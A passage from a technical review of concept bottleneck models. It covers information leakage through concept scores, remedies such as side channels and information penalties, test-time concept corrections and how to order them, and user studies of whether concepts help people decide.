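Hard values don't eliminate leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that a hard layer can still pass unintended information through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. The potential for leakage grows quickly with the number of concepts. A bird model with 112 concepts and 97% concept accuracy gets about three concepts wrong per photograph. There are 227,920 ways to choose three concepts out of 112, so the pattern of errors could carry almost 18 bits, more than twice what it takes to name the species, without lowering the model's 97% concept accuracy.

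Independent training doesn't train the encoder to develop such a code, and a label predictor trained only on true concept labels couldn't use it. Hard values are therefore safest with independent training.

That combination can't supply a concept missing from the list, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 for birds and 20 for the hospital records. They train the label predictor on these units and the *true* values of the named concepts. A second small network learns to predict the unnamed units from the named concepts alone. A user can switch to those predictions to get an answer that depends on the image only through the named concepts.

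Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

If four equally common species differ only in stripes and crest, a list containing only "striped chest" supplies one of the two bits needed to tell them apart, so its completeness is 0.5. In the researchers' tests, the side channel recovered the accuracy that the hard models lost when concepts were missing. Corrections still worked about as well as in a model with the full list, except when the list covered only one or two groups of bird attributes.

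### A penalty on extra information

Other methods keep continuous scores and penalise the information in them. They rely on a distinction from statistics, where a score is *sufficient* for a concept if it keeps all the available information about it, and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else. The usual concept penalty rewards only sufficiency, so a score that encoded the entire photograph could satisfy it perfectly.

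*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty for the rest. Its target is I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that score z_j gives about the image once the true label of concept j is known. In the notation used for joint training, the model minimises

L_Y + β L_C + γ Σ_j D_KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ).

The last term compares two distributions. The first, p, is the encoder's score for this image plus random noise with a variance of 1. The second, q, also has a variance of 1, and its centre is +3 if the concept is labelled present and −3 if it is labelled absent. For two such distributions, the divergence D_KL is half the squared distance between their centres. Training therefore pulls every "absent" score towards −3, and the noise blurs the differences that remain.

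In the earlier digit model, a score of 0.02 for "is a 4" meant odd and 0.08 meant even. As logits, those are about −3.89 and −2.44. With noise of variance 1 added, even the best threshold would tell odd from even correctly only 77% of the time, down from 100%. The encoder could move the two logits further apart to overcome the noise, but the penalty grows with the square of their distance from −3, and γ sets the weight of that penalty.

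The paper tested the method with incomplete concept lists. Knowing the listed concepts leaves some uncertainty about the omitted properties, and the paper measured what share of it the scores removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty. MPI3D, like Shapes3D, is a set of images whose underlying properties are known exactly.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
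|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all the measured leakage. Accuracy collapsed, as it should without leakage, because the listed concepts carry little information about the answer, and hard models scored about the same. Results on the photographs were less encouraging. Leakage barely changed on CIFAR-10, and the change on CUB was within the variation between runs, yet accuracy fell by three or four points on both. The paper acknowledges that removing leakage completely is difficult when images vary a lot.

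A weaker penalty on Shapes3D cut measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%, far above the 30% that the listed concepts allow. The leakage measure covered only the colours of the floor and wall, whereas the task was to name the object's shape, so the scores must still have carried the shape. Such a measure should therefore include the task's answer among the properties it tests.

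The method makes corrections simpler because +3 and −3 have fixed meanings. With weak and medium penalties, the models generally improved more with partial corrections than competing models did, including sequential hard models.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises a broader quantity. It maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where C is now the layer of predicted concepts and Z is the internal representation from which the model computes them. The last term counts everything the concept layer reveals about the image, including what it is supposed to reveal. A perfect yes-or-no score for a concept present in half the photographs carries one bit about the image. This objective penalises that bit, while the previous one doesn't, so the first two terms have to protect it.

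In the reported results on CUB, the penalty unexpectedly raised task accuracy for every type of bottleneck tested, for instance from 70.8% to 72.7% for a soft joint model and from 76.1% to 77.7% for a sequential hard one. The soft model's impurity score, which measures how well concepts predict one another beyond what the true labels allow, fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. Results on Animals with Attributes 2 were mixed. The concept list for CUB was complete in the main accuracy tests, which may be why removing extra information did not lower accuracy there.

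It isn't clear that the penalty caused these gains. The researchers tried six values of β and got inconclusive results. They also found that the ordinary model's concepts held less information about the image than the penalised model's, the reverse of what the penalty should produce. They attribute this to ordinary models compressing indiscriminately and losing useful information. But the penalised models also use a probabilistic approximation that the ordinary models lack, which may account for some of the improvement.

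### Training against a leakage score

A builder can also add a leakage score directly to the training loss. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this in a model called f-CBM, which takes images, text or both. For each concept, the added penalty is

( [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y) )².

This penalty is the concepts-task leakage score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, squared instead of cut off at zero, so it also penalises a concept score that carries less information about the answer than the true concept does. Programs often estimate mutual information by sorting scores into bins, but a small change in a score usually leaves that estimate unchanged, so training gets no gradient from it. Moreau and colleagues instead place a small bell curve over each score and add the curves up, which makes the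 estimate change smoothly.

f-CBM also replaces the linear label predictor. It learns a curve, rather than a single weight, for each pair of concept and class, and adds the curves' values to get the class score. A reader can plot each curve. For news articles, the contribution of "championships" to the class "Sports" rises with the concept score and then levels off. The extra flexibility matters because a label predictor that is too simple encourages leakage.

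On articles from four news categories, each paired with an image, f-CBM reached 97.7% accuracy, against 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. Its leakage score was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for an independently trained model and 0.388 for a label-free one. In a separate test, the leakage penalty reduced the leakage score by 73% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The effect was easy to see in the concept "athletic performance", whose scores early in training differed between articles on food, music and technology for no good reason. Later in training, the three distributions nearly merged.

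On the harder task of classifying 15 bird species from CUB, f-CBM scored 79.3%, compared with 66.2% for the independent model, but was still 12 points below the unrestricted network. Its leakage was only slightly lower than the independent model's, 0.026 against 0.032. With a larger image-and-text network, f-CBM leaked more than the independent model, 0.045 against 0.025, although the paper states that f-CBM has the lowest leakage on every dataset.

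A low leakage score is also less informative when the model was trained to reduce it. The penalty is calculated for one concept at a time, so it misses cases where two concept scores reveal the answer only in combination. The change in accuracy when concepts are corrected is better evidence, because f-CBM didn't train on it. On the news data, f-CBM's accuracy kept rising as Moreau and colleagues corrected more concepts, while accuracy fell for a rival model trained with a temporary side channel.

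### The case for benign leakage

Whichever remedy is used, a model without leakage can't be accurate if its concept list omits something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, because concepts are expensive to label and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Getting the list from a language model doesn't solve the problem, since label-free models are usually also less accurate than unrestricted networks. He concludes that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

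He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. For both, he assumes that each concept's representation consists of C̄_i, the part that a correction overwrites, and R_i, the remainder. R stands for all the remainders together, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for those concepts' true values.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything the image reveals about the answer that the true concepts leave out.
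- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

Consider the four species again, with "striped chest" as the only named concept and one unnamed unit. If the unnamed unit encodes the crest, sufficiency and localisation both hold, because the unit and the stripes score each supply one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the unit encodes the species instead, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails. The stripes score then adds no information, so correcting it may not change the predicted label.

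To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint loss:

L_total = L_joint + λ_int L_int, where L_int is the average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ).

To compute L_int, the model processes the image, replaces all the concept scores with their true values while leaving any unnamed units unchanged, and computes the loss on the resulting label prediction. In a model with no unnamed units, this means training the label predictor on the true concept values. Havasi and colleagues had trained their side channel in much the same way. When Espinosa Zarlenga added the term to a concept embedding model, training took only about 10% longer.

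His main test used 22 concepts, from 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups chosen at random. He compared an independently trained bottleneck with a hybrid model that had 500 unnamed units and was trained with the new term.

| Measure | Independent | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid was almost 26 points more accurate, and its concept predictions were about as good. Its accuracy also rose as he corrected concepts, and after several corrections it exceeded what the independent model achieved with all 22 concepts correct. Without the new term, corrections had barely changed the accuracy of large hybrids trained on this short list.

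He then looked at the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model had 4.31 of the five in common. Two independent models that started from different random values shared 4.45, and the difference isn't statistically significant. A hybrid without the new term shared only 2.01. He suggests that if a model like the independent one counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

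The term had similar effects on several other datasets, as long as corrections didn't overwrite the leaked information. On an animal task with only 9 of 85 concepts, it made jointly trained soft bottlenecks more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but correcting concepts then lowered the joint models' accuracy. Those models have no separate units for extra information, so each correction also erased any that the concept's score had carried.

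### What 500 unnamed units contribute

The overlap in top weights is good evidence that L_int changes how the hybrid uses its named concepts, but poor evidence of how much the unnamed units matter. Suppose the five largest weights belong to concepts and equal 2 each. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so these concepts add at most 10 to a species' total. If each of the 500 unnamed units adds 0.1, they add 50 in total, even though none of their weights is in the top five.

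The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because the unnamed units can take any value. Multiplying all their values by ten and dividing their weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the units down the ranking. The accuracies are more informative. They imply that the hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent model got wrong.

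Even a model that improves when its concepts are corrected may rely little on them. Zabounidis and colleagues' hybrid on CUB improved when they supplied the true concepts, yet it lost little accuracy when they supplied another bird's concepts. L_int may well prevent this, but it isn't guaranteed to. If the unnamed units encode the whole species, the model can use them to answer correctly when all the true concepts are supplied, and L_int is then close to zero.

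Espinosa Zarlenga recognises this gap. His proof that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency assumes localisation, for which he relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. He argues that encoding only what the concepts lack should be simpler for the unnamed units than encoding the concepts a second time. As support, he trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept penalty, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values during training. Afterwards, those units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 81%. This result covers only the overwritten units, so it doesn't show that the other units had stopped encoding the same concepts. On a dataset of scenes with only about 20 images per class, he also switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training, to stop them from memorising images and to make the label predictor rely more on the concepts.

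There are more direct tests that require little or no further training. One is to give the hybrid another image's concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues did. Another is to compare the model's answers with and without image-specific information in the side channel, using the agreement score from *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga reports neither test for his hybrid.

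### Partial explanations and hidden causes

He replies that a partial explanation is still useful. Experts often explain their judgments only partially, and when the concept list is short, a model without leakage explains the task no more fully. Benign leakage would even prevent the harm in the earlier cancer example, because a separate unit would hold the information about spread, and correcting the tumour grade would not change that information.

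The pathologist still wouldn't know what the unnamed unit had detected. It might be the tumour's spread or which hospital's scanner made the image. A partial explanation can show that tumour grade contributed to a recommendation, but it can't rule out that something else determined it.

Espinosa Zarlenga answers that when the concept set is incomplete, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. An incomplete set can't fully explain the correct answer, which depends on things the set omits, but it can still explain the model's own prediction. If the concept values are rounded and there is no side channel, those values and the label predictor completely determine what the model predicts. It may remain unclear how the encoder arrived at the values, but a person can compare each one with the image.

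He also objects that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable, because researchers haven't agreed on a definition. A narrow, testable definition is enough here, which is that a model must give the same answer to any two inputs with the same concept values. The rounded bottleneck has this property, unlike a hybrid that uses its unnamed units.

Critics worry that leakage lets a model learn shortcuts, such as relying on the scanner, or that it violates fairness or privacy. In *Position*, the slides for his conference presentation, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) doubts only the claims about corrections and interpretability. In the paper, he accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but argues that all deep networks can learn shortcuts, not just concept-based models, so researchers should study them with the existing methods for making networks robust. Makonnen and colleagues, by contrast,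 class leakage itself as a form of shortcut learning.

Removing leakage wouldn't remove shortcuts, since an encoder can still predict "black wings" from a crow's head. But some people choose a bottleneck because they want to restrict what can influence the answer, and it doesn't help them that an ordinary network would have the same problem.

### Uses that favour each side

A lender that must show that an applicant's gender didn't affect a decision needs a model that predicts only from the named concepts. With hard concepts, independent training and no side channel, an auditor can inspect the full list of inputs to the decision. Gender could still affect the decision through a concept that correlates with it, or through an encoder that misjudges women more often, but the auditor can check for both. The same design suits a scientist who wants to know whether a set of named findings is enough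 to predict a disease, because a leaky model could be accurate even if the findings weren't enough. Leakage is also riskier when the model will be used on data unlike its training data.

Leakage is easier to justify when a wrong answer does more harm than an incomplete reason, and when someone can check the answer by other means. A birdwatcher with a field guide would sensibly prefer 73% accuracy to 48%. A radiologist who uses the model to decide which scans to read first, and then reads them all, might make the same choice. In these uses, L_int adds little overhead, provided the builder also tests how much the unnamed units contribute.

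If the missing concept is known and can be labelled, as cancer spread can, adding it to the list is better than either option. Otherwise, a builder can run a strict model alongside a leaky one and warn the user when the two give different answers, since the named concepts may not account for the leaky model's answer in those cases. The two bird models above would trigger this warning on at least a quarter of the photographs.

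## Correcting concepts at test time

After a person overwrites a concept score, only the label predictor has to run again, so the new answer takes almost no computation. Corrections mainly take the person's time, and since 2020 researchers have looked for ways to gain more accuracy from each one. In most of the experiments below, a program simulates the person by copying in the dataset's concept labels.

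### Simulated corrections to knees and birds

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced the encoder's findings with the true ones, in a fixed order worked out on held-out data. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the error (RMSE) in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the true findings came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show whether they do.

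The independently trained model gained most from corrections, and the joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse, because predicted concept values differ from true ones. For example, an encoder might return about 2 for joint spaces whose true narrowing is 3. A label predictor trained on these scores learns to treat 2 as severe. When someone corrects the score to 3, the predictor receives a value it rarely or never saw in training and may predict too high a grade. An independently trained predictor avoids this problem because it was trained on the true values.

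Correcting the bird concepts took two extra steps. For models that pass on logits, Koh and colleagues chose the corrected values by the percentile rule described earlier. They also corrected related concepts together, because the 112 yes-or-no concepts describe only 28 properties, such as wing colour. If the encoder gives "red wing" 0.8 and "black wing" 0.3, a person who answers "black" has also ruled out red. Changing only the "black wing" score would give the label predictor high scores for both colours.

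Accuracy on the birds rose substantially, but only after Koh and colleagues corrected several groups of concepts. They picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

### What the simulated person knows

Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic, because their simulated expert never errs and all birds of a species share the same labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the problem with shared labels. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a few show white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. A person who enters "white" for a white-bellied tern can therefore push the model away from the right species. For these birds, corrections reduced the error only when they changed the score to the majority's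 value, which is false for the photographed bird.

Shared labels also make it hard for a non-expert to improve on the encoder, because the encoder matches those labels more often than the crowdworkers' own marks do. If a crowdworker replaced randomly chosen scores with their own marks, the concept layer would on average move further from the labels that the predictor learned from. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept raises the task error on CUB by 25%.

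When a part is out of view, the person correcting concepts should leave its score alone. Koh and colleagues corrected a concept only if the photograph showed the relevant part, but a common practice is to enter 0 for anything that can't be seen. A black tern with its wings out of frame still has black wings, so a 0 for "black wing" is wrong. Shin and colleagues tried entering 0s on photographs for which the encoder already had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error kept rising as they made more corrections, to over seven times its starting value.

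The knee labels have a different weakness. Many of their zeros stand for findings that nobody recorded in people with low grades, so a simulated correction to 0 can reveal that the grade is low. A radiologist's reading of the same x-ray wouldn't contain that hint.

On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with concept labels from experts, Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the error of their sequential and joint models, whichever concepts they corrected first. More generally, the error on SkinCon stayed at around 29% even with every concept corrected, while on CUB it fell to zero. They suspected that SkinCon's concept list is too short. When they hid half of the concepts in synthetic data, an error of about 13% remained after they corrected the rest.

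### Which concept to ask about first

Ideally, a person would first correct the concept that improves the prediction most, but identifying it requires the true concept values. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for scoring concepts using only the model's outputs. Below, ĉ is the predicted probability of a concept, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to 0 or 1. H is entropy, and D_KL measures how far one prediction is from another.

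- Uncertainty: 1 / |ĉ − 0.5|, which is largest for scores near 0.5.
- Contribution: |ĉ × ∂f/∂ĉ|, summed over the classes, which is the score times the predictor's sensitivity to it.
- Expected change: (1 − ĉ) D_KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ D_KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).
- Expected gain in certainty: H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉ) H(ŷ₀) − ĉ H(ŷ₁). The paper prints this with the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concept first.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already proposed a rule called CooP that includes the price of each answer:

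score = α H(ĉ) + β |E[p] − p| − γ q.

Here p is the probability of the class the model currently predicts, E[p] is the average of p over the concept being present or absent, and q is the cost of asking. They rescaled each term to run from 0 to 1 and tuned the three weights on held-out data.

The rules can give different results even in a tiny model. The table applies four of these measures to the earlier three-concept bird model, in which correcting "striped chest" reversed the answer.

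| Concept | Score | Uncertainty | Contribution | Expected change | CooP's middle term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| White throat | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Crested head | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

Uncertainty and expected change both rank the chest first. Contribution ranks the throat first, because multiplying by the score gives more weight to concepts that the encoder already predicts are present. CooP's middle term ranks the crest first, because it averages the possible outcomes before measuring the change. Confirming stripes would raise the probability of species A by 0.51 and ruling them out would lower it by 0.12, but the two shifts nearly cancel when weighted by their chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The uncertainty term in the full CooP score partly makes up for this. On CUB, Chauhan and colleagues found that each of the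 two terms alone beat a fixed order, and that the combination beat both.

Correcting the most uncertain concepts first can save a lot of work. Shin and colleagues needed only 12 corrections this way to halve the error on CUB, compared with 43 in random order. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, they needed 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. The saving falls from 72% to 36%, probably because averaging the uncertainty over a group hides the one concept in it that matters. A group contains four concepts on average, but a person can correct it by answering one question, such as "what colour is the wing?", so correcting 7 groups may well take less time than answering 12 yes-or-no questions.

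Sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of images also helped, because difficult images could get more of them. No rule for choosing which concepts to correct was best everywhere. Expected change led on SkinCon by a smaller margin, while expected gain in certainty did worse than random order on sequential and joint models.

The last two rules need 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor, or 226 for 112 concepts. This is negligible compared with an expert's time when f is one linear layer. The effort needed for each answer matters more. For chest x-rays with 13 findings, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and set the relative effort at 1 for findings that are very easy to label, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. Including these values in the score improved performance for the same total effort.

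When every question had the same cost, CooP clearly beat fixed orders after five questions, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper's abstract reports 5–10% over competitive methods, while its results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. An idealised rule that used the true answer did noticeably better than CooP.

The savings on birds probably overstate what a person could achieve. A score is often uncertain because the photograph hides the feature. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, CooP selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. Someone looking at the same photograph would struggle to answer either question, but the simulated person could because the answers came from the species' shared labels. The method would work better for a birdwatcher who can still see the bird.

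### Making one correction go further

Correcting a group together is the simplest way for one answer to change several scores. Models that learn how concepts depend on each other can also update concepts in other groups. In the latent class model described earlier, confirming black wings on a bird in silhouette raised the probability of a dark body from 0.5 to 0.82. This reduced the uncertainty about the body from 1 bit to 0.68, so a program that recalculates its scores after each answer may sensibly ask about something else next. Mistakes spread in the same way. If the wings only looked black against the light, the person's error would raise the probability of a dark body by just as much.

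A correction can also carry over to later images. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, added a memory to an independently trained bottleneck. For each image that the model got wrong, the memory stores the encoder's internal representation of the image and the correction a person made. For a new image, the system finds the nearest stored representation and, if the distance is below a threshold, applies the stored correction without asking anyone. The researchers looked for the largest threshold at which reusing corrections didn't lower overall accuracy.

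The table gives task accuracy in percent. The last column shows the same bottleneck after further training on the data behind the corrections.

| Test | No memory | With memory | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, altered copies of the corrected photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Odd or even digits, with few 9s in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Odd or even digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

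The memory helped in every test, but further training helped more in two of the three, and by a wide margin on the coloured digits. The CUB test is also easy, because its new images are copies of the photographs whose concepts were corrected, with blur, noise or other changes added. It shows that the memory works on altered copies of a photograph, but not that it works when a different bird needs the same correction. In a harder test, a model trained on handwritten digits had to classify house numbers as odd or even. Reusing corrections raised its accuracy from 51.0%, about the level of guessing, to 57.3%.

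Steinmann and colleagues also argue that a memory is useful because a user can inspect it, add to it without retraining, and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. Being able to delete corrections matters because the method assumes that people's corrections are right, and a bad one would affect every similar image until someone removed it.

The memory can also flag images for a person to check. On CUB, correcting the flagged images achieved 75.5% of the largest possible gain in accuracy. Correcting images for which the model's final answer had low confidence achieved 70.1%, and correcting random images achieved 34.3%.

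### When the person may be wrong

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the person correcting the concepts is always right. They give each concept and the final answer an extra possible output that means "ask the person". If the model supplies a value itself, the penalty is 1 for a wrong value and 0 for a right one. If it asks, the penalty is a fixed amount d (λ in the paper), plus 1 if the person is wrong. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than d.

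Suppose d, the penalty for asking a person, is 0.1 and the model has a 20% chance of getting "cone-shaped bill" wrong. Asking a person who errs 5% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.15, which is lower than the model's 0.20. If the person errs 15% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.25, so the model's own prediction should be used. Counting errors gives no useful gradient for training, so Pugnana and colleagues minimise a smooth substitute. They prove that this leads to the same best choices if the parts of the model that predict different values share no parameters.

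They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 broad concepts, which can't distinguish a deer from a cat. Real people supplied the class labels, but the answers about concepts were simulated and always right. With d = 0, accuracy was 98.4%, and the model still gave about 82% of the final answers itself. Accuracy was 90.7% with help only on concepts and 91.9% with help only on the class. Even perfect answers about concepts can't make up for missing concepts, so someone also has to be available to give the final answer.

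On CUB, the simulated person could be wrong about concepts, based on the uncertainty that the crowdworkers had reported, but was always right about the species. The option to query concepts then gave no advantage over querying only the species. This fits the earlier comparison between crowdworkers and encoders, and is more realistic than the large gains with a perfect corrector. The method can still help identify what is unclear in an image. For one sparrow, it selected five concepts for the person to label, including the underparts, which were partly behind grass. The person got some of them wrong, but the answers still corrected the predicted species.

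Pugnana and colleagues penalize asking for a concept as much as asking for the final answer, although naming a colour is usually easier than naming a species. They also treat the concepts as unrelated, so they don't use the answer about one to decide whether to ask about another.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections would be especially valuable on images unlike the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections lose much of their effect on such images in models that let extra information bypass the concepts.

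In an ordinary bottleneck with probability scores, each correction brings the concept layer closer to the values the label predictor was trained on. In a concept embedding model, the vectors still depend on the noise even when every concept is right. The extra information in the vectors helps on ordinary photographs but does harm on unfamiliar ones, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

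They propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those concepts. A model that falls short is less accurate than a classifier that ignores the image and uses only the person's answers.

The remedy described earlier, a model called MixCEM, adds a fixed part c̄ to an image-specific part r that shrinks as the concept prediction becomes less certain:

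c = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) r.

H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability p. Suppose that one entry of c̄ is 2 and that noise has pushed the matching entry of r to 6. After a correction to "present", the label predictor receives about 2.2 if p = 0.6, where the entropy is 0.97, but about 7.5 if p = 0.99, where the entropy is only 0.08. The protection therefore depends on the encoder's predictions being uncertain for unfamiliar images. Its predictions were less certain on noisy photographs, and the researchers also adjust the probabilities after training to better reflect the true uncertainty. But a confident prediction on an unfamiliar image would still let most of r through.

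Training also penalizes wrong answers based on only the fixed parts and the true concepts, which serves a similar purpose to the loss that makes leaky models correctable. It removes r for randomly chosen concepts, so the label predictor learns to predict without it.

With 22 concepts on clean CUB photographs, MixCEM was as accurate as the embedding model (74.5% against 74.4%), while an ordinary bottleneck reached 56.5%. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM reached 29.7% and the embedding model 24.1%. Both had lost most of their accuracy, so how well they recover with corrections matters more. The largest differences were on noisy animal photographs with nine concepts, where MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the embedding model's and up to 41% higher than that of a variant trained specifically to benefit from corrections.

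MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but fell below it on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the researchers blame noisy concept labels. It also didn't always return to its accuracy on clean images when the concept list was incomplete. If an image is too degraded for the expert to identify the concepts, the expert can't make the corrections that the method relies on.

### What a changed answer proves

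Suppose a birdwatcher raises the "striped chest" score from 0.2 to 1, and the model's answer changes from species B to the correct answer, species A. This shows only that the label predictor gives a different answer after this change when the other scores stay the same. It doesn't show that the model used the bird's chest to reach its first answer, or that stripes are what make a bird species A.

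A tester can check whether the model responds to its concepts in general by entering wrong values as well as right ones over many images. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does this and reports that entirely wrong values lowered accuracy more in a model called LDCBM than in a concept embedding model. A model that bypasses its concept layer should lose less accuracy, so the larger drop suggests that LDCBM depends more on its concept scores. The earlier tests of side channels showed that correct values alone can't reveal this dependence.

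The changed answer doesn't show that the model had used the bird's chest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a correction as replacing the internal value tied to a concept, and that value may contain more than the concept. In the earlier digit model, correcting the "is a 4" score changed the answer only because the score carried information about odd and even numbers. The "striped chest" score could likewise have come from the shape of the bird's head. Testing this would require changing only the stripes in the photograph and checking whether the score and the answer change.

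An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the model ignored the concept, either. If a white throat and a crested head are each enough to identify the species, correcting only one of them may not change the prediction.

As the swelling example showed, corrections also aren't evidence about causes in the world. This matters most when someone uses the model to try out treatments. A surgeon might set "bone spur" to 0 to see how removing the spur would affect a patient's knee. The predicted grade would probably fall, because knees without spurs tend to have milder arthritis. The surgeon would need evidence from patients who had the operation to learn whether it helps.

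## Whether concepts help the people who use them

Until recently, there was little evidence about how real people, rather than simulated ones, use a concept layer. In one of the few earlier studies, Furby and colleagues (2025) had 13 people per group play Blackjack with a bottleneck model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* is much larger, with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions.

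### Emails and sparrows

In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the second, 342 people judged whether birds were Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Each participant classified ten items. The researchers chose one task that is familiar to most people but uses concepts they may disagree about, such as whether an email has an "operational tone", and another that few people know but that uses concepts anyone can check, such as whether a bird has a striped chest.

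Both models used six concepts, three indicating each class. One group of participants got no help, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the rest. A fourth could also click the boxes to change them and see the label update. The researchers gave each participant ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight, and did not tell participants whether their answers were correct.

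The table gives the participants' accuracy in percent. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded results in the other sparrow columns, so they could be off by up to five points.

| Group | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
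| Concepts that can be changed | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

On emails, all three supported groups beat the unaided one, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The people with concepts scored about three points higher than the 80% they would have scored by always accepting the model's label.

Concepts seemed to help most on the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's label. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons), and people who could change the concepts did not significantly outperform the label-only group. People with fixed concepts were about as accurate as people with no help. The concepts may have kept people from being misled by a wrong label, but there is no sign that they helped people notice anything they would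 have missed on their own.

On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group, and the label-only group did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group. When the model was wrong (last column), people who saw fixed concepts were right about half the time, compared with about 69% for people with no help. None of the differences in that column was statistically significant, and each person saw only two such birds, but the pattern is what we would expect if the boxes made the model more persuasive whether or not it was right.

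The unaided group in the sparrow study may also be a poor baseline. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, in which case the study underestimates the benefit of support.

### Which concepts people changed

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). As a group, participants mostly changed concepts that the model had got wrong. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones on sparrows, and 22% and 9% on emails. A simulated expert would have corrected every wrong concept, but these participants left at least two-thirds of them unchanged.

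Changing concepts was associated with better answers only on sparrows. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept, and on 79% of the others. Excluding people who never clicked raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

This comparison is between people who chose to make an effort and a group that also includes those who didn't. The researchers reply that motivation can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who didn't make an effort brought no comparable improvement in the email study. This only partly answers the objection, since effort may help more with sparrows, where looking harder at the picture reveals the answer.

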